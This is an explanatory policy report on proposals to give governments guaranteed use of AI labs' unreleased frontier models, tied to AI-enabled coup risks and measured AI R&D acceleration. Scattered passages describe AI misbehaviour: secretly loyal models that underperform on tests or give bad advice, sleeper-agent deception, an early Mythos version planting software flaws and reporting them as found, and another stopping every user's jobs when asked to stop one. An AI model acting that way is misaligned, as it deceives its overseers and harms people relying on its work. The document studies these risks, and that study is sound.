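# Guaranteed government use of the most capable AI models inside AI companies

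## What is being proposed, and how does it differ from safety testing?

Guaranteed government use of frontier AI models is a proposed rule for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. These companies, or labs, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, normally use a new model internally for weeks or months before customers can buy it, and they may never release it. In the strongest form of the proposal, named government bodies could start using a model on the same day as the lab, for their own work such as securing networks, analysing intelligence and planning. The lab could not refuse them access or cut it off later. One purpose is to prevent a lab's leaders from having sole use of a model more capable than any available to public officials.

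The closest published version of this proposal is *Under the Radar*, a July 2026 policy paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration. Under one of its options, the President would require top companies to submit a new model to the National Security Agency (NSA, the US code-breaking and signals-intelligence agency), the Treasury and other bodies as soon as the model matches or beats the company's best on a classified set of tests. The institute's reasons concern hackers, foreign spies and untrustworthy employees more than the labs' leaders. The institute is more certain that the government must know about such models than that it must have them, and concludes by calling for "visibility, and probably access". People use "access" to mean knowing about a model, testing it or working with it, though these are different things.

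### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Software runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little each time, until the outputs are good. Running the finished model is called inference, and every answer uses computing power. The same weights can therefore serve one analyst or a million, depending on how much hardware is available, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without asking the lab.

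Before releasing a newly trained model, a lab's staff spend weeks teaching it to refuse harmful requests, building infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improving it on important tasks, according to the America First Policy Institute. The refusals, together with filters that block certain requests, are the model's safeguards. The lab's employees can use the model before this work is finished. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

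Labs now often give a few chosen outsiders access to a model after internal use begins and before public sale. OpenAI did this as early as 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages and shared versions with partners, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public and, through a programme named Project Glasswing, offered it to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic later put a model of that class, Fable, on general sale, but it was a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. A public release therefore does not always close the access gap, the difference between what insiders and outsiders can do with AI, because outsiders may get a less capable model.

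### Inside the lab

It is hard for outsiders to see how people inside AI companies use a model before its release. The fullest attempt to describe this is by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that built it, and argue that the conditions of internal use can differ a lot from those customers encounter.

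Safeguards may be weaker on models used inside a lab than on those it sells. For research, labs build, but do not sell, "helpful-only" models that comply with every request, including harmful ones. If such a model powers an internal tool, an employee can do things with it that a customer cannot. Stix and colleagues expect labs to face internal pressure to weaken safeguards, since safeguards often reduce capability somewhat and the commercial reasons for them (reputation, reliable products) matter less when there are no customers.

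An internal copy of the model may also have wider permissions than a customer's copy, which works with whatever the customer supplies. The internal copy might read the company's code and research, use its computing clusters, write the training code for its own successor, and merge that code into the company's systems faster than engineers can review it.

Stix and colleagues describe a range of who might have access to a model inside a company, from all staff, to selected teams, to a handful of leaders. They expect little meaningful oversight if only those few leaders have access. They also point to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. An employee who could set it freely could instruct the model to always act in that employee's interest. Their closest real example is Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its system prompt reportedly once contained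 an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemed to confirm it. Outsiders had a chance to notice because Grok 3 was a public product.

Stix and colleagues acknowledged that much of this was inference when it appeared in April 2025. One of their few hard facts was that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. The evidence on how heavily labs use their own models has improved since. According to OpenAI figures relayed in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside developers pay. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that the Astra model had probably been the company's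 biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux is not a neutral source on his own company's model, but the usage figures are consistent with his account. The figures don't cover safeguards or who holds the widest permissions, and on those subjects the 2025 account is still mostly educated guesswork.

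As of December 2026, the leading labs hold models stronger than the ones they sell. In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources described a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control of it. In August, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that automated research inside a leading company could widen the gap between internal and public models and so increase the imbalance of power, though it called the risk speculative.

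### Information, testing and use

In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that this could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving it for security tests of classified networks. Arrangements for sharing information, testing models and using them operationally differ in what the government gets. Information sharing gives it the lab's account of what a model can do, testing gives it its own measurement, and operational use gives it completed work.

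Information alone can lead the government to act. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the government over several months that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA then brought forward a public warning and issued guidelines for companies, and the administration asked the labs to pause that line of work. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did. Disclosure worked in this case, but it also had limits, since the labs did the research with their own models and the government reacted to what they reported.

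Testing goes further, and the United States has a working system for it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the labs' main point of contact for testing. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI made similar agreements in 2024, which continue under updated memoranda of understanding.

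Under these agreements, CAISI evaluates models before and after public release and does related research. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models can do. The work can take place in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. *US to evaluate upcoming models* lists the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health among the taskforce's members.

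The national security agencies that already have access to the labs' best models have it for measurement. NIST describes evaluation, research and information sharing, and mentions no arrangement for an agency to use a model for its own tasks. Suppose an NSA specialist joins an evaluation of an unreleased model and has it look for flaws in software chosen for the exercise. The result is a report on how good the model is at finding flaws, and the evaluation ends once there have been enough queries to measure that. In operational use, the same specialist would run the model on the agency's own networks, and the result would be a list of flaws to fix, followed by another list the next week.

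Safety testing and government use also require different kinds of access, so even a generous testing agreement does not gradually become a right of use. In a discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum essay mainly about independent safety researchers, one contributor observed that people who study a model benefit especially from being able to retrain it or inspect its internal workings, while people who want work out of it care more about having the strongest version, in quantity, without refusals that interrupt the job. An evaluator could be allowed to retrain and inspect a model and still be unable to run it for a day's ordinary work.

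A power to hold models back differs from both guaranteed access and safety testing. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, in what amounts to a secret regulatory regime. Unless such a decision also binds the lab's own staff, people who already have the model can keep using it while everyone else waits longer. A government that relied on this power alone could therefore widen the access gap.

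### Where versions of the proposal differ

Even proposals for operational use can differ in what triggers access, who gets it, how much use they provide and how enforceable they are.

The trigger determines when the government's right to use a model begins. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the government's voluntary review of models with strong hacking abilities, ties that review to a coming release, and officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). By then, a lab's staff may have been using the model for months. The America First Policy Institute would apply the trigger when a model equals or passes the lab's previous best, whatever its stage of development, partly because a company could otherwise claim that it never meant to release that version. But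 the tests it relies on measure hacking, so they could miss a model that was ordinary at hacking and outstanding at AI research, at least until the government writes tests for other abilities, as the institute recommends. Starting from the first day of internal use avoids this problem, but someone has to define use and decide, for example, whether it includes a few engineers trying out a half-trained version.

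The America First Policy Institute names the NSA and the Treasury as recipients because it wants agencies that can strengthen the country's defences to have the model first. Someone more worried about concentrated power might choose different recipients, or want several that can watch one another. *Model access for third-parties* says that government access to the best internal models might be good, but raises a concern about a government having much better access than the public.

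It is easy to overlook how much use a guarantee of access provides. *Model access for third-parties* lists five sources of an access gap: models that are never released, delays before release, safeguards that bind only outsiders, high prices or usage limits, and no way to tune a model to one's own tasks. A right that begins on the first day of internal use addresses only the first two unless its terms also cover the others. Based on OpenAI's figures, to give a thousand employees what the median OpenAI researcher used in August 2026, an agency would need more than $600,000 of inference a day, or upwards of $150 million over 250 working days. The America First Policy Institute's option does not specify an amount.

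A guarantee of government use would be legally enforceable, unlike a voluntary arrangement. The CAISI agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are memoranda of understanding, which usually create no duty a court would enforce. The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. RUSI points out that it gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to demand documents from developers and to evaluate their general-purpose models. Those powers are binding, but they cover information and testing, not use. The NSA already uses versions of Anthropic's frontier model Mythos experimentally, Defense One reports, under exceptions it obtained from the company. A guarantee would give the government a legal right to that kind of use, as the EU already has for testing.

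## Why would government use of the best models check the people who run a lab?

Most of the reasoning for giving the state a legal right to use a lab's models, as a check on the lab's leaders, comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies the social effects of very advanced AI. They examine how a small group, or even one person, could illegitimately seize a state, and they think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt this. They recommend that labs share their models' capabilities with several independent parties, including parts of government, but they don't propose a guaranteed right for the government to use the models.

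The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as hacking, weapons design and strategy. No model that existed in April 2025 came close to this. Such AI could be dangerous if it obeyed one leader regardless of the law, if it were secretly loyal to one person, or simply because only a few people could use it. Government access is most directly relevant to the last of these dangers.

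### The exclusive-access argument

The first premise is that a few people may come to have much stronger AI than everyone else. Forethought expects rising training costs to reduce the number of leading labs, and thinks a lab that automates its own research could pull far ahead of its competitors. A government might also merge the labs into one project on security grounds. Access could narrow within each lab too, because many employees now use the strongest models for research, and they would no longer need them if AI systems did that research. A chief executive could then restrict the most dangerous abilities to a few people, while demanding unmonitored use of them on the grounds of productivity. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* also thought access within the leading company could plausibly shrink to fewer and fewer staff, possibly in a secret unit.

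Outsiders might not know how capable a lab's internal models are. When Forethought published its report, no rule required labs to disclose this, and a model loyal to particular people could underperform on tests if they asked it to.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows how few people can control a lab. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public investors split the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy. A separate trust, which had four trustees in October 2026, elects a majority of the board. So eleven people have formal control of one of the leading labs. Power is at least divided between founders and trustees, and if most of the founders can't agree on a vote, their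 share follows the public's. But these rules cover electing directors and approving corporate decisions, and don't settle who may run an unreleased model or for what purpose.

The second premise is that exclusive access would make seizing power feasible. Coups have always needed accomplices, though sometimes very few. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. Plotters mostly need everyone else to stay out of the way. Forethought describes several ways AI could help them. If armies come to rely on autonomous drones and robots, someone with far better hacking tools than the defenders could disable some of them and commandeer the rest. A company with a near monopoly on advanced AI could design weapons and build them in automated factories, with no workers to raise the alarm. Plotters could also use AI for more traditional methods, such as finding gaps in constitutional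 law, running propaganda campaigns, or breaking into military communications to make it look as if the coup has already succeeded.

These routes depend on different technologies. Hacking a robot army is possible only once one exists, and secret weapons factories require robotics far beyond today's. The traditional methods require neither, but Forethought is unsure how far AI will surpass people at politics and persuasion.

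The third premise is that sharing the abilities removes the advantage. Forethought argues that if everyone had them, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could resist with equally good tools. On this view, the danger comes more from the gap in abilities between the plotters and their opponents than from how capable the model is.

Sharing a model that can hack or design weapons is risky because each new holder might misuse it or have it stolen. A chart in Forethought's report shows the trade-off: as the number of holders grows, the risk of a coup falls, but the risk from proliferation, the spread of dangerous abilities to people who would use them for harm, rises. The case for government access depends on the effect of adding the first few holders. Going from one holder to four ends a monopoly, and three well-guarded agencies probably add little to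 the chance that a terrorist gets the model. Going from a thousand holders to a million does much less to prevent coups and helps terrorists much more. Because of this trade-off, Forethought would share strategic advice far more widely than weapons design.

However, nobody has measured either curve. Counting holders can also mislead, because five agencies that take orders from the same president are closer to one holder than to five for this purpose.

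### What Mythos changed

A year after Forethought's report, Anthropic's Mythos model made part of the argument less hypothetical. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a forum post from May 2026, says that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The post argues that with such a model, a smaller group than before could cause well-aimed political disruption.

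Its scenario starts with a small group that has early access to the model. The group looks for weaknesses in politically important infrastructure and times an attack to coincide with an election, a succession or a constitutional crisis. Institutions struggle to coordinate and the public loses trust in them. The group then uses its existing connections in politics, the bureaucracy or the security services to claim authority while the defenders are still catching up. It can do all this without robot soldiers. A second post, *The coup that arrived early*, likewise treats exclusive access to hacking ability as the first of the dangers Forethought identified to become real.

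"Exclusive" overstates the position in 2026, because Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase were among the organisations that received Mythos through Project Glasswing, and the NSA has used versions of it. The May post also claims only that Mythos makes the early steps (getting access, finding weaknesses and choosing the moment) more plausible. Using a blackout to take power would still require allies whom other people will obey.

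The post's objection to who made these decisions is stronger. Anthropic used its own criteria to choose which infrastructure to protect and which organisations to trust. The post accepts that the company behaved responsibly, but objects that no public body had set rules for the decision. A guarantee would change this at least for the state, whose ability to defend itself would no longer depend on a company choosing to give it access.

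### How government use could work as a check

Having a model doesn't restrain anyone by itself. Agencies would have to do something with it, and there are four main possibilities.

The most straightforward use is to repair the state's own systems before anyone can use the model to attack them. Forethought recommends using powerful hacking abilities to strengthen the defences of governments, essential infrastructure and the labs before those abilities become widely available. Several people should monitor the work, since looking for a flaw to fix is hard to distinguish from looking for one to exploit. An agency would need permission to run the model on its real networks, including classified ones, and enough engineers to make the repairs. This use has the most evidence behind it because Mythos already finds such flaws, and the repairs are worth making even if no executive ever plots an attack.

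This check could fail as models improve. Anthropic said of Glasswing that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years, while AI was likely to improve substantially within months. The lab's next model may find flaws that the government's current one missed, so a right to a single model would soon lose much of its value. An attacker also needs only one serious flaw that defenders haven't fixed. And if the military's contractors all design their systems with the same lab's AI, most of those systems may share the same flaw.

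Detecting misuse and hidden loyalties is harder. A secretly loyal model would seem to follow the law while working for one person, and might pass that loyalty on to the models it helped build. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, although in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Forethought worries that a lab's insiders could outmatch auditors with weaker AI, even if finding a hidden loyalty is no harder in principle than planting one. Government investigators with access to the lab's own best model could have thousands of copies read training code and search records of internal use for signs of tampering.

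But investigators also need someone to hand over the code and the records. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings and its training data, and ideally the training code with a detailed history of changes. A right to use the model for everyday work includes none of these. The model that investigators mainly rely on may also be compromised, since a secretly loyal model could conceal problems in a copy of itself. They would need a model of similar strength from another lab, which is a good reason for a guarantee to cover several companies instead of only the leader.

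Government could also use the model to get strategic advice as good as what insiders get. Suppose a lab's leaders are planning a series of contracts that would leave several departments unable to function without the lab. They could use the best model to test many versions of the plan against how officials would likely react. Officials with the same model could ask it where the contracts lead, what the company would gain from each clause and which laws apply. Forethought says trusted outsiders should have the same level of access as the lab's executives and the head of state.

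For this to work, officials need enough computing power to get answers comparable to the lab's, and someone with authority has to ask the right questions and act on the answers in time. A secretly loyal model could defeat the check by giving the government subtly bad advice. The check could also fail if the lab runs the service on its own machines and can read the officials' questions, because it would then learn what they are worried about.

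Finally, government use might deter people from trying to seize power. Forethought suspects that many of those who might try would do so only if they had an easy opening. Removing the opening could then prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could still get round the safeguards. A commenter on the May post adds an idea from the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who treats a coup as a coordination problem in which soldiers and officials try to end up on the winning side. The commenter compares sole possession of Mythos to holding a radio station in Libya in 1969, the year of Muammar Gaddafi's coup. A station helps plotters persuade everyone that they have already won, which would be harder if the state were known to have the same asset.

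Insiders will be deterred only if they know that the government has the model and believe that it uses the model well, so a secret government programme would deter nobody. Deterrence also fails if insiders have a better model that the government doesn't know about, and it does little against someone who is reckless or convinced they have a mission.

### Do rival labs already supply the check?

If several labs have similarly capable models, nobody has exclusive access and the first premise is false. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, described "constant leapfrogging of model capabilities between labs" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). According to the May post on Mythos, there was also no credible reason to expect other leading labs to stay far behind.

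Forethought considers the risk much higher with a single dominant project, but still serious with several, because the executives of any of them could exploit their position. A rival lab also has no duty to defend the state. Its model protects government networks only if the government can use it, and the rival's strongest model may be unreleased too. The race also may not stay close if the first lab to automate its research can turn a short lead into a long one.

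So competition weakens the case for urgency more than the case for access. It also makes access more useful, because officials with rights at two or three labs can use one company's model to check another's and keep working if one company turns hostile.

### Does a state with law, force and money need matching AI?

A government can arrest a chief executive, freeze a company's accounts and stop its exports. RUSI saw the 2026 export control directive as a direct demonstration of the control the United States can exert over any AI lab. Anthropic had one of the world's best hacking models, but this gave it no obvious way to resist. Axios reported that Mythos came back online in June 2026, on a limited basis, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The state also has resources that labs lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint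 for a federal framework* cites access to classified intelligence as one that no private company can replicate.

There is also evidence on the other side. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make labs submit their models for vetting, which is a much milder demand than a right of use. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the government as dependent on and exposed to a company it was openly at odds with. Legal remedies are also slow. Forethought points out that complex antitrust cases often take years, that new legislation can too, and that a company can use the time to lobby or to hide its size behind subsidiaries. That would be too slow if AI had begun to do a decade of weapons research in months.

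The state's ordinary powers work well against conduct it can see and has time to answer. To arrest an executive, the police need to know what the executive is doing, and the state's communications, weapons and payment systems have to keep working in the meantime. The police don't need to match the lab at designing drugs or writing software. This argument supports government use of the best models for defence and investigation. It gives much less support to the idea that a state must match the lab at everything. That idea depends on AI becoming so good at strategy that human officials can no longer follow what is happening to them.

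### Might officials be the greater danger?

Guaranteed government use, meant to restrain lab executives, could give a head of state the AI needed to seize power. A head of state already has an army, a police force and a legal claim to obedience, none of which a lab's chief executive has. In one scenario in Forethought's 2025 report, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency and gains sole use of an AI workforce that excels at politics and law. The AI workforce helps the leader's party win landslides and helps the leader prosecute opponents. It then carries out a cyberattack that the leader blames on a foreign power to justify emergency rule.

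Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) focuses on this danger. Governments will use the most capable AI in areas where they have exclusive powers and existing checks are weak, such as military force, intelligence, surveillance and criminal punishment. Companies can't police what officials do with their models, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Legislatures often lack access and expertise, and much of the activity is secret.

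AI could also replace the people who now refuse unlawful orders. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused such orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. An AI system trained only to follow instructions would have carried them out. Forethought mentions reports that the US military has already used Anthropic's Claude in its raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in Iran. It also notes that Executive Order 14409 gives parts of the government privileged access to some models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, the organisations chosen to receive them before general release.

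In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees a similar drift in American policy, with officials limiting the best models to selected partners and moving control over AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. Leicht doesn't think anyone planned this, and says that officials often partly reverse such moves but that power keeps consolidating. In *AI-enabled coups*, a forum discussion of Forethought's report, one commenter imagined leaders using the fear of a coup to justify putting their own allies in charge of the labs. The commenter offered this as a possibility to consider, not a prediction, but a right of access could come with demands about who supervises it.

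*Model access for third-parties* mentions in passing the concern that a government might have much better access than the public, but gives no argument for it. There is a good reason for the concern, though. Journalists, opposition parties and defence lawyers use the models the public can buy. If the government has far better ones, the access gap between a lab and the state is replaced by one between the state and the people who are supposed to hold it to account.

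Forethought's reply is to spread access widely enough that no single leader controls it. The 2025 report proposes including the legislature as well as the executive, people from more than one party, and trusted foreign governments. The 2026 paper adds ways to monitor how each body uses the models. Agencies would have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to congressional committees or to a court like the one that oversees intelligence surveillance. Whistleblowers in national security agencies could take their concerns to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would get more capacity to examine secret uses of AI. Legislators and judges would get training and their own AI tools. Forethought also supports work on models that follow the law even when an official tells them to break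 it.

This is a good design for a guarantee, but it is less clear that anyone would adopt it, since a president would have to accept scrutiny from political opponents. Forethought hopes leaders will support such limits while none of them knows who will be in a position to abuse the technology. It also thinks the limits could be added to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass.

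The America First Policy Institute's option falls well short of this standard. The recipients it names, the NSA and the Treasury, both answer to the President, so it would add only about one independent holder of the model besides the lab. Adding Congress later through another bill wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the President would have the advantage in the meantime and could use it to block the bill.

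## How much does a delay of a few months matter?

Labs would probably more readily accept a government right to use a model that begins when the model is released than one that begins when they start using it themselves. The earlier start is worth insisting on only if a few months make a real difference, which depends on how fast AI is improving.

If a lab keeps each new model to itself for three months, an agency that waits for the release is always three months behind. While progress is slow, the delay matters little, because the agency's model is nearly as good as the lab's. But if the lab's models speed up the development of their successors, the lab makes more and more progress in those three months. According to *Model access for third-parties*, such delays did little harm before Anthropic's Mythos model, since each new model was only slightly better than the last.

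### A forecast of the gap

The essay illustrates the problem with numbers from the AI Futures model, a forecast of how AI might automate its own development. In the forecast, AI can take over a lab's coding in June 2028, outperforms top human experts in February 2029 and is far beyond them by May 2029. The table gives the research speed of insiders and of outsiders whose models are three or six months older. Research speed is how many times faster software research goes with AI than without it. Each ratio is the insiders' speed divided by the outsiders'.

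| Date in the forecast | Insiders | Three months behind | Ratio | Six months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | 1.4 | about 1.5 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 189 |

In June 2028, outsiders who are three months behind need six weeks to do what insiders do in a little over four weeks. By May 2029, insiders do more than four and a half years' worth of unaided research in a day, while outsiders three months behind do twelve weeks' worth.

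The ratios grow because the forecast doubling time for research speed falls from nearly seven months to about three weeks. If research speed kept doubling every six months, the ratio for a three-month delay would stay at about 1.4. Even for a one-month delay, the ratio would rise from about 1.1 in June 2028 to about 2.7 by May 2029 if growth were smooth within each quarter.

These are rough forecasts, and the essay puts question marks beside the outsiders' figures for June 2028. The essay also says the table probably overstates the gap, because outsiders will mostly work in fields where AI helps less than it does in software research. An agency looking for flaws in software might still face something like the gap in the table, because that work is close to what labs do all day. The gap would probably be smaller for diplomacy or running informants. The gap is also in research speed, and producing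 a plan twenty times faster doesn't make it twenty times better.

The delays may get longer. The author expects this mainly because governments, which are slow, will play a bigger part in release decisions, and because more capable models will need more vetting. However, labs' need for revenue gives them a reason to release sooner.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

There is evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, though nobody has measured anything like the speeds forecast for 2029. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

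Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains how METR reached its estimate. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

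METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code as they used to. But writing code is only part of research, so this figure is weaker evidence about the pace of progress than METR's estimate.

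METR's estimate compares the growth of benchmark scores in two periods, while the forecast compares research with and without AI, so the two don't belong on the same curve. But METR's estimate does give a simple way to judge how much a delay matters. At twice the old pace, a model that is three months out of date is as far behind as a six-month-old model used to be. Across the range METR considers plausible, a three-month delay is equivalent to roughly four to nine months at the old pace. This effect is modest compared with the forecast for 2029, but waiting for release already leaves the government further behind than the same wait did in 2025.

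Someone who follows only public releases could easily miss the acceleration in AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, with public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once unreleased models are included, so the people who would lose most by waiting for public releases are also the most likely to underestimate that loss.

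Outsiders also can't properly check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. It removed estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, among other things. METR itself didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

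An earlier episode shows how much a lab's public account can omit. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private version put the central estimate just below 2 and treated a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement may have been true, but an official deciding how urgently to seek access would have learned much more from the private version.

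### Six weeks with Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test case because Anthropic published the date on which its staff got it. The first early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic announced the model and its limited release to partners on 7 April, so staff had a version for 42 days before the announcement. A few outside pilot users also had early versions, and some government organisations received the model for evaluation.

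If Executive Order 14409 had already been in force, its preview of up to 30 days before trusted partners get access could have let agencies start using Mythos as early as 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff. That would have removed most of the delay, but only because Anthropic gave partners access quickly. If the company had kept Mythos to itself for six months, the same preview would have left the government five months behind. Because the preview is counted back from release, it guarantees the government a lead over other outsiders but doesn't limit the lab's lead over the government.

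Someone would also have to know the release date a month ahead. Anthropic decided on a limited release after its tests showed how good the model was at hacking, and it may not have decided this by 8 March.

At METR's estimated pace, AI models now progress as much in six weeks as they did in about twelve weeks at the old rate. That average probably understates the effect of this delay, because Mythos was an unusually large step. Anthropic had earlier asked its Opus 4.6 model to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a later version of the exercise, Mythos could do this very reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. For six weeks, Anthropic's staff had a model that was far better at producing such attacks than the company's best public model.

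Anthropic attributed the model's unusually large gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. If that is right, a short delay can matter a lot if it comes when a lab has just made a big advance, even if the feedback loop in the AI Futures forecast never starts.

Starting on the first day has a drawback, however, because early versions can be worse and less predictable. When Anthropic asked early versions of Mythos to find flaws in software, in very rare cases they inserted flaws and reported them as if they had already been there. Anthropic saw this only in isolated test environments, but it is an alarming fault in a tool for securing government networks. In another case, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user. Anthropic had reviewed the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, but it discovered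 the most worrying behaviour only afterwards, by monitoring that use. An agency could deal with this by running early versions on copies of its systems and waiting for a later version before letting the model change anything live.

### When does internal use begin?

A right that begins with "first internal use" needs to define that term, because a model isn't finished and put into use on a single day. Labs save and test successive versions, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic gave the first deployable snapshot of Mythos to a small testing group for the 24-hour review, made it available to more staff on 24 February, and then kept changing the training in response to problems. The version it described in April was a later snapshot.

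If the right began with the first tested snapshot, agencies would receive a stream of half-trained models of little use to them. If it began with the final version, a lab could use a model for months and call it unfinished. Making the right depend on a minimum number of users would be even worse, because it would exempt a model that only the chief executive and a few allies could use, which the proposal is mainly meant to prevent.

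It makes more sense to define use by its purpose. The right could begin when anyone at the lab, or any software acting for it, first uses any version of the model for something other than training or evaluating that model. For Mythos, the right would have begun on 24 February, unless the testing group did ordinary work with it during the review. The definition has to include software because a model can be valuable without an employee typing a request. For example, labs use existing models to generate training data for new ones, as Anthropic did for Mythos.

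Testing a model can still look like using it for work. During its review, Anthropic ran Mythos on a week's worth of real coding requests from its staff to see how it would behave. If engineers had kept the code, the test would also have been ordinary work. A lab that wanted to delay the government's access could call months of such use an evaluation. A time limit would help. Any version still running after, say, two weeks would count as in use, whatever the lab called it. Anthropic's review took one day, so a two-week limit need not interfere with a quick safety check. Longer evaluations could continue, but the government would have access during them.

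The right would also have to cover later versions of the model, so that the agency could always use the same version as the company's staff. An agency entitled only to the first snapshot of Mythos would have kept using the version with the most faults while Anthropic's staff moved on to better ones.

Labs could fairly complain that all this is complicated, but release is also hard to define. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. A right tied to release would have to specify which version counted.

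Unlike a release, the start of internal use is known only to the lab. Anthropic disclosed the 24 February date in a document published on 7 April, after the 42 days had passed. A guarantee would therefore have to require labs to notify the government on the day they start using a model, and to keep records of its use that inspectors could later check against the reported date.

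## What access has the US government obtained so far?

No US agency has a standing legal right to use a model that its developer is withholding. The NSA has used such a model, but only because Anthropic allowed it. Since then, officials have gained a good deal of influence over when labs release their models and to whom, but much less over whether the government itself can use them.

### How agencies came to use Mythos

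Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before announcing it on 7 April 2026. According to a Bloomberg report published in the Miami Herald as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, the talks covered both attack and defence. Participants included staff from CAISI and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell urged Wall Street leaders to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their systems. A week later, the Treasury was still trying to get the model for the same purpose.

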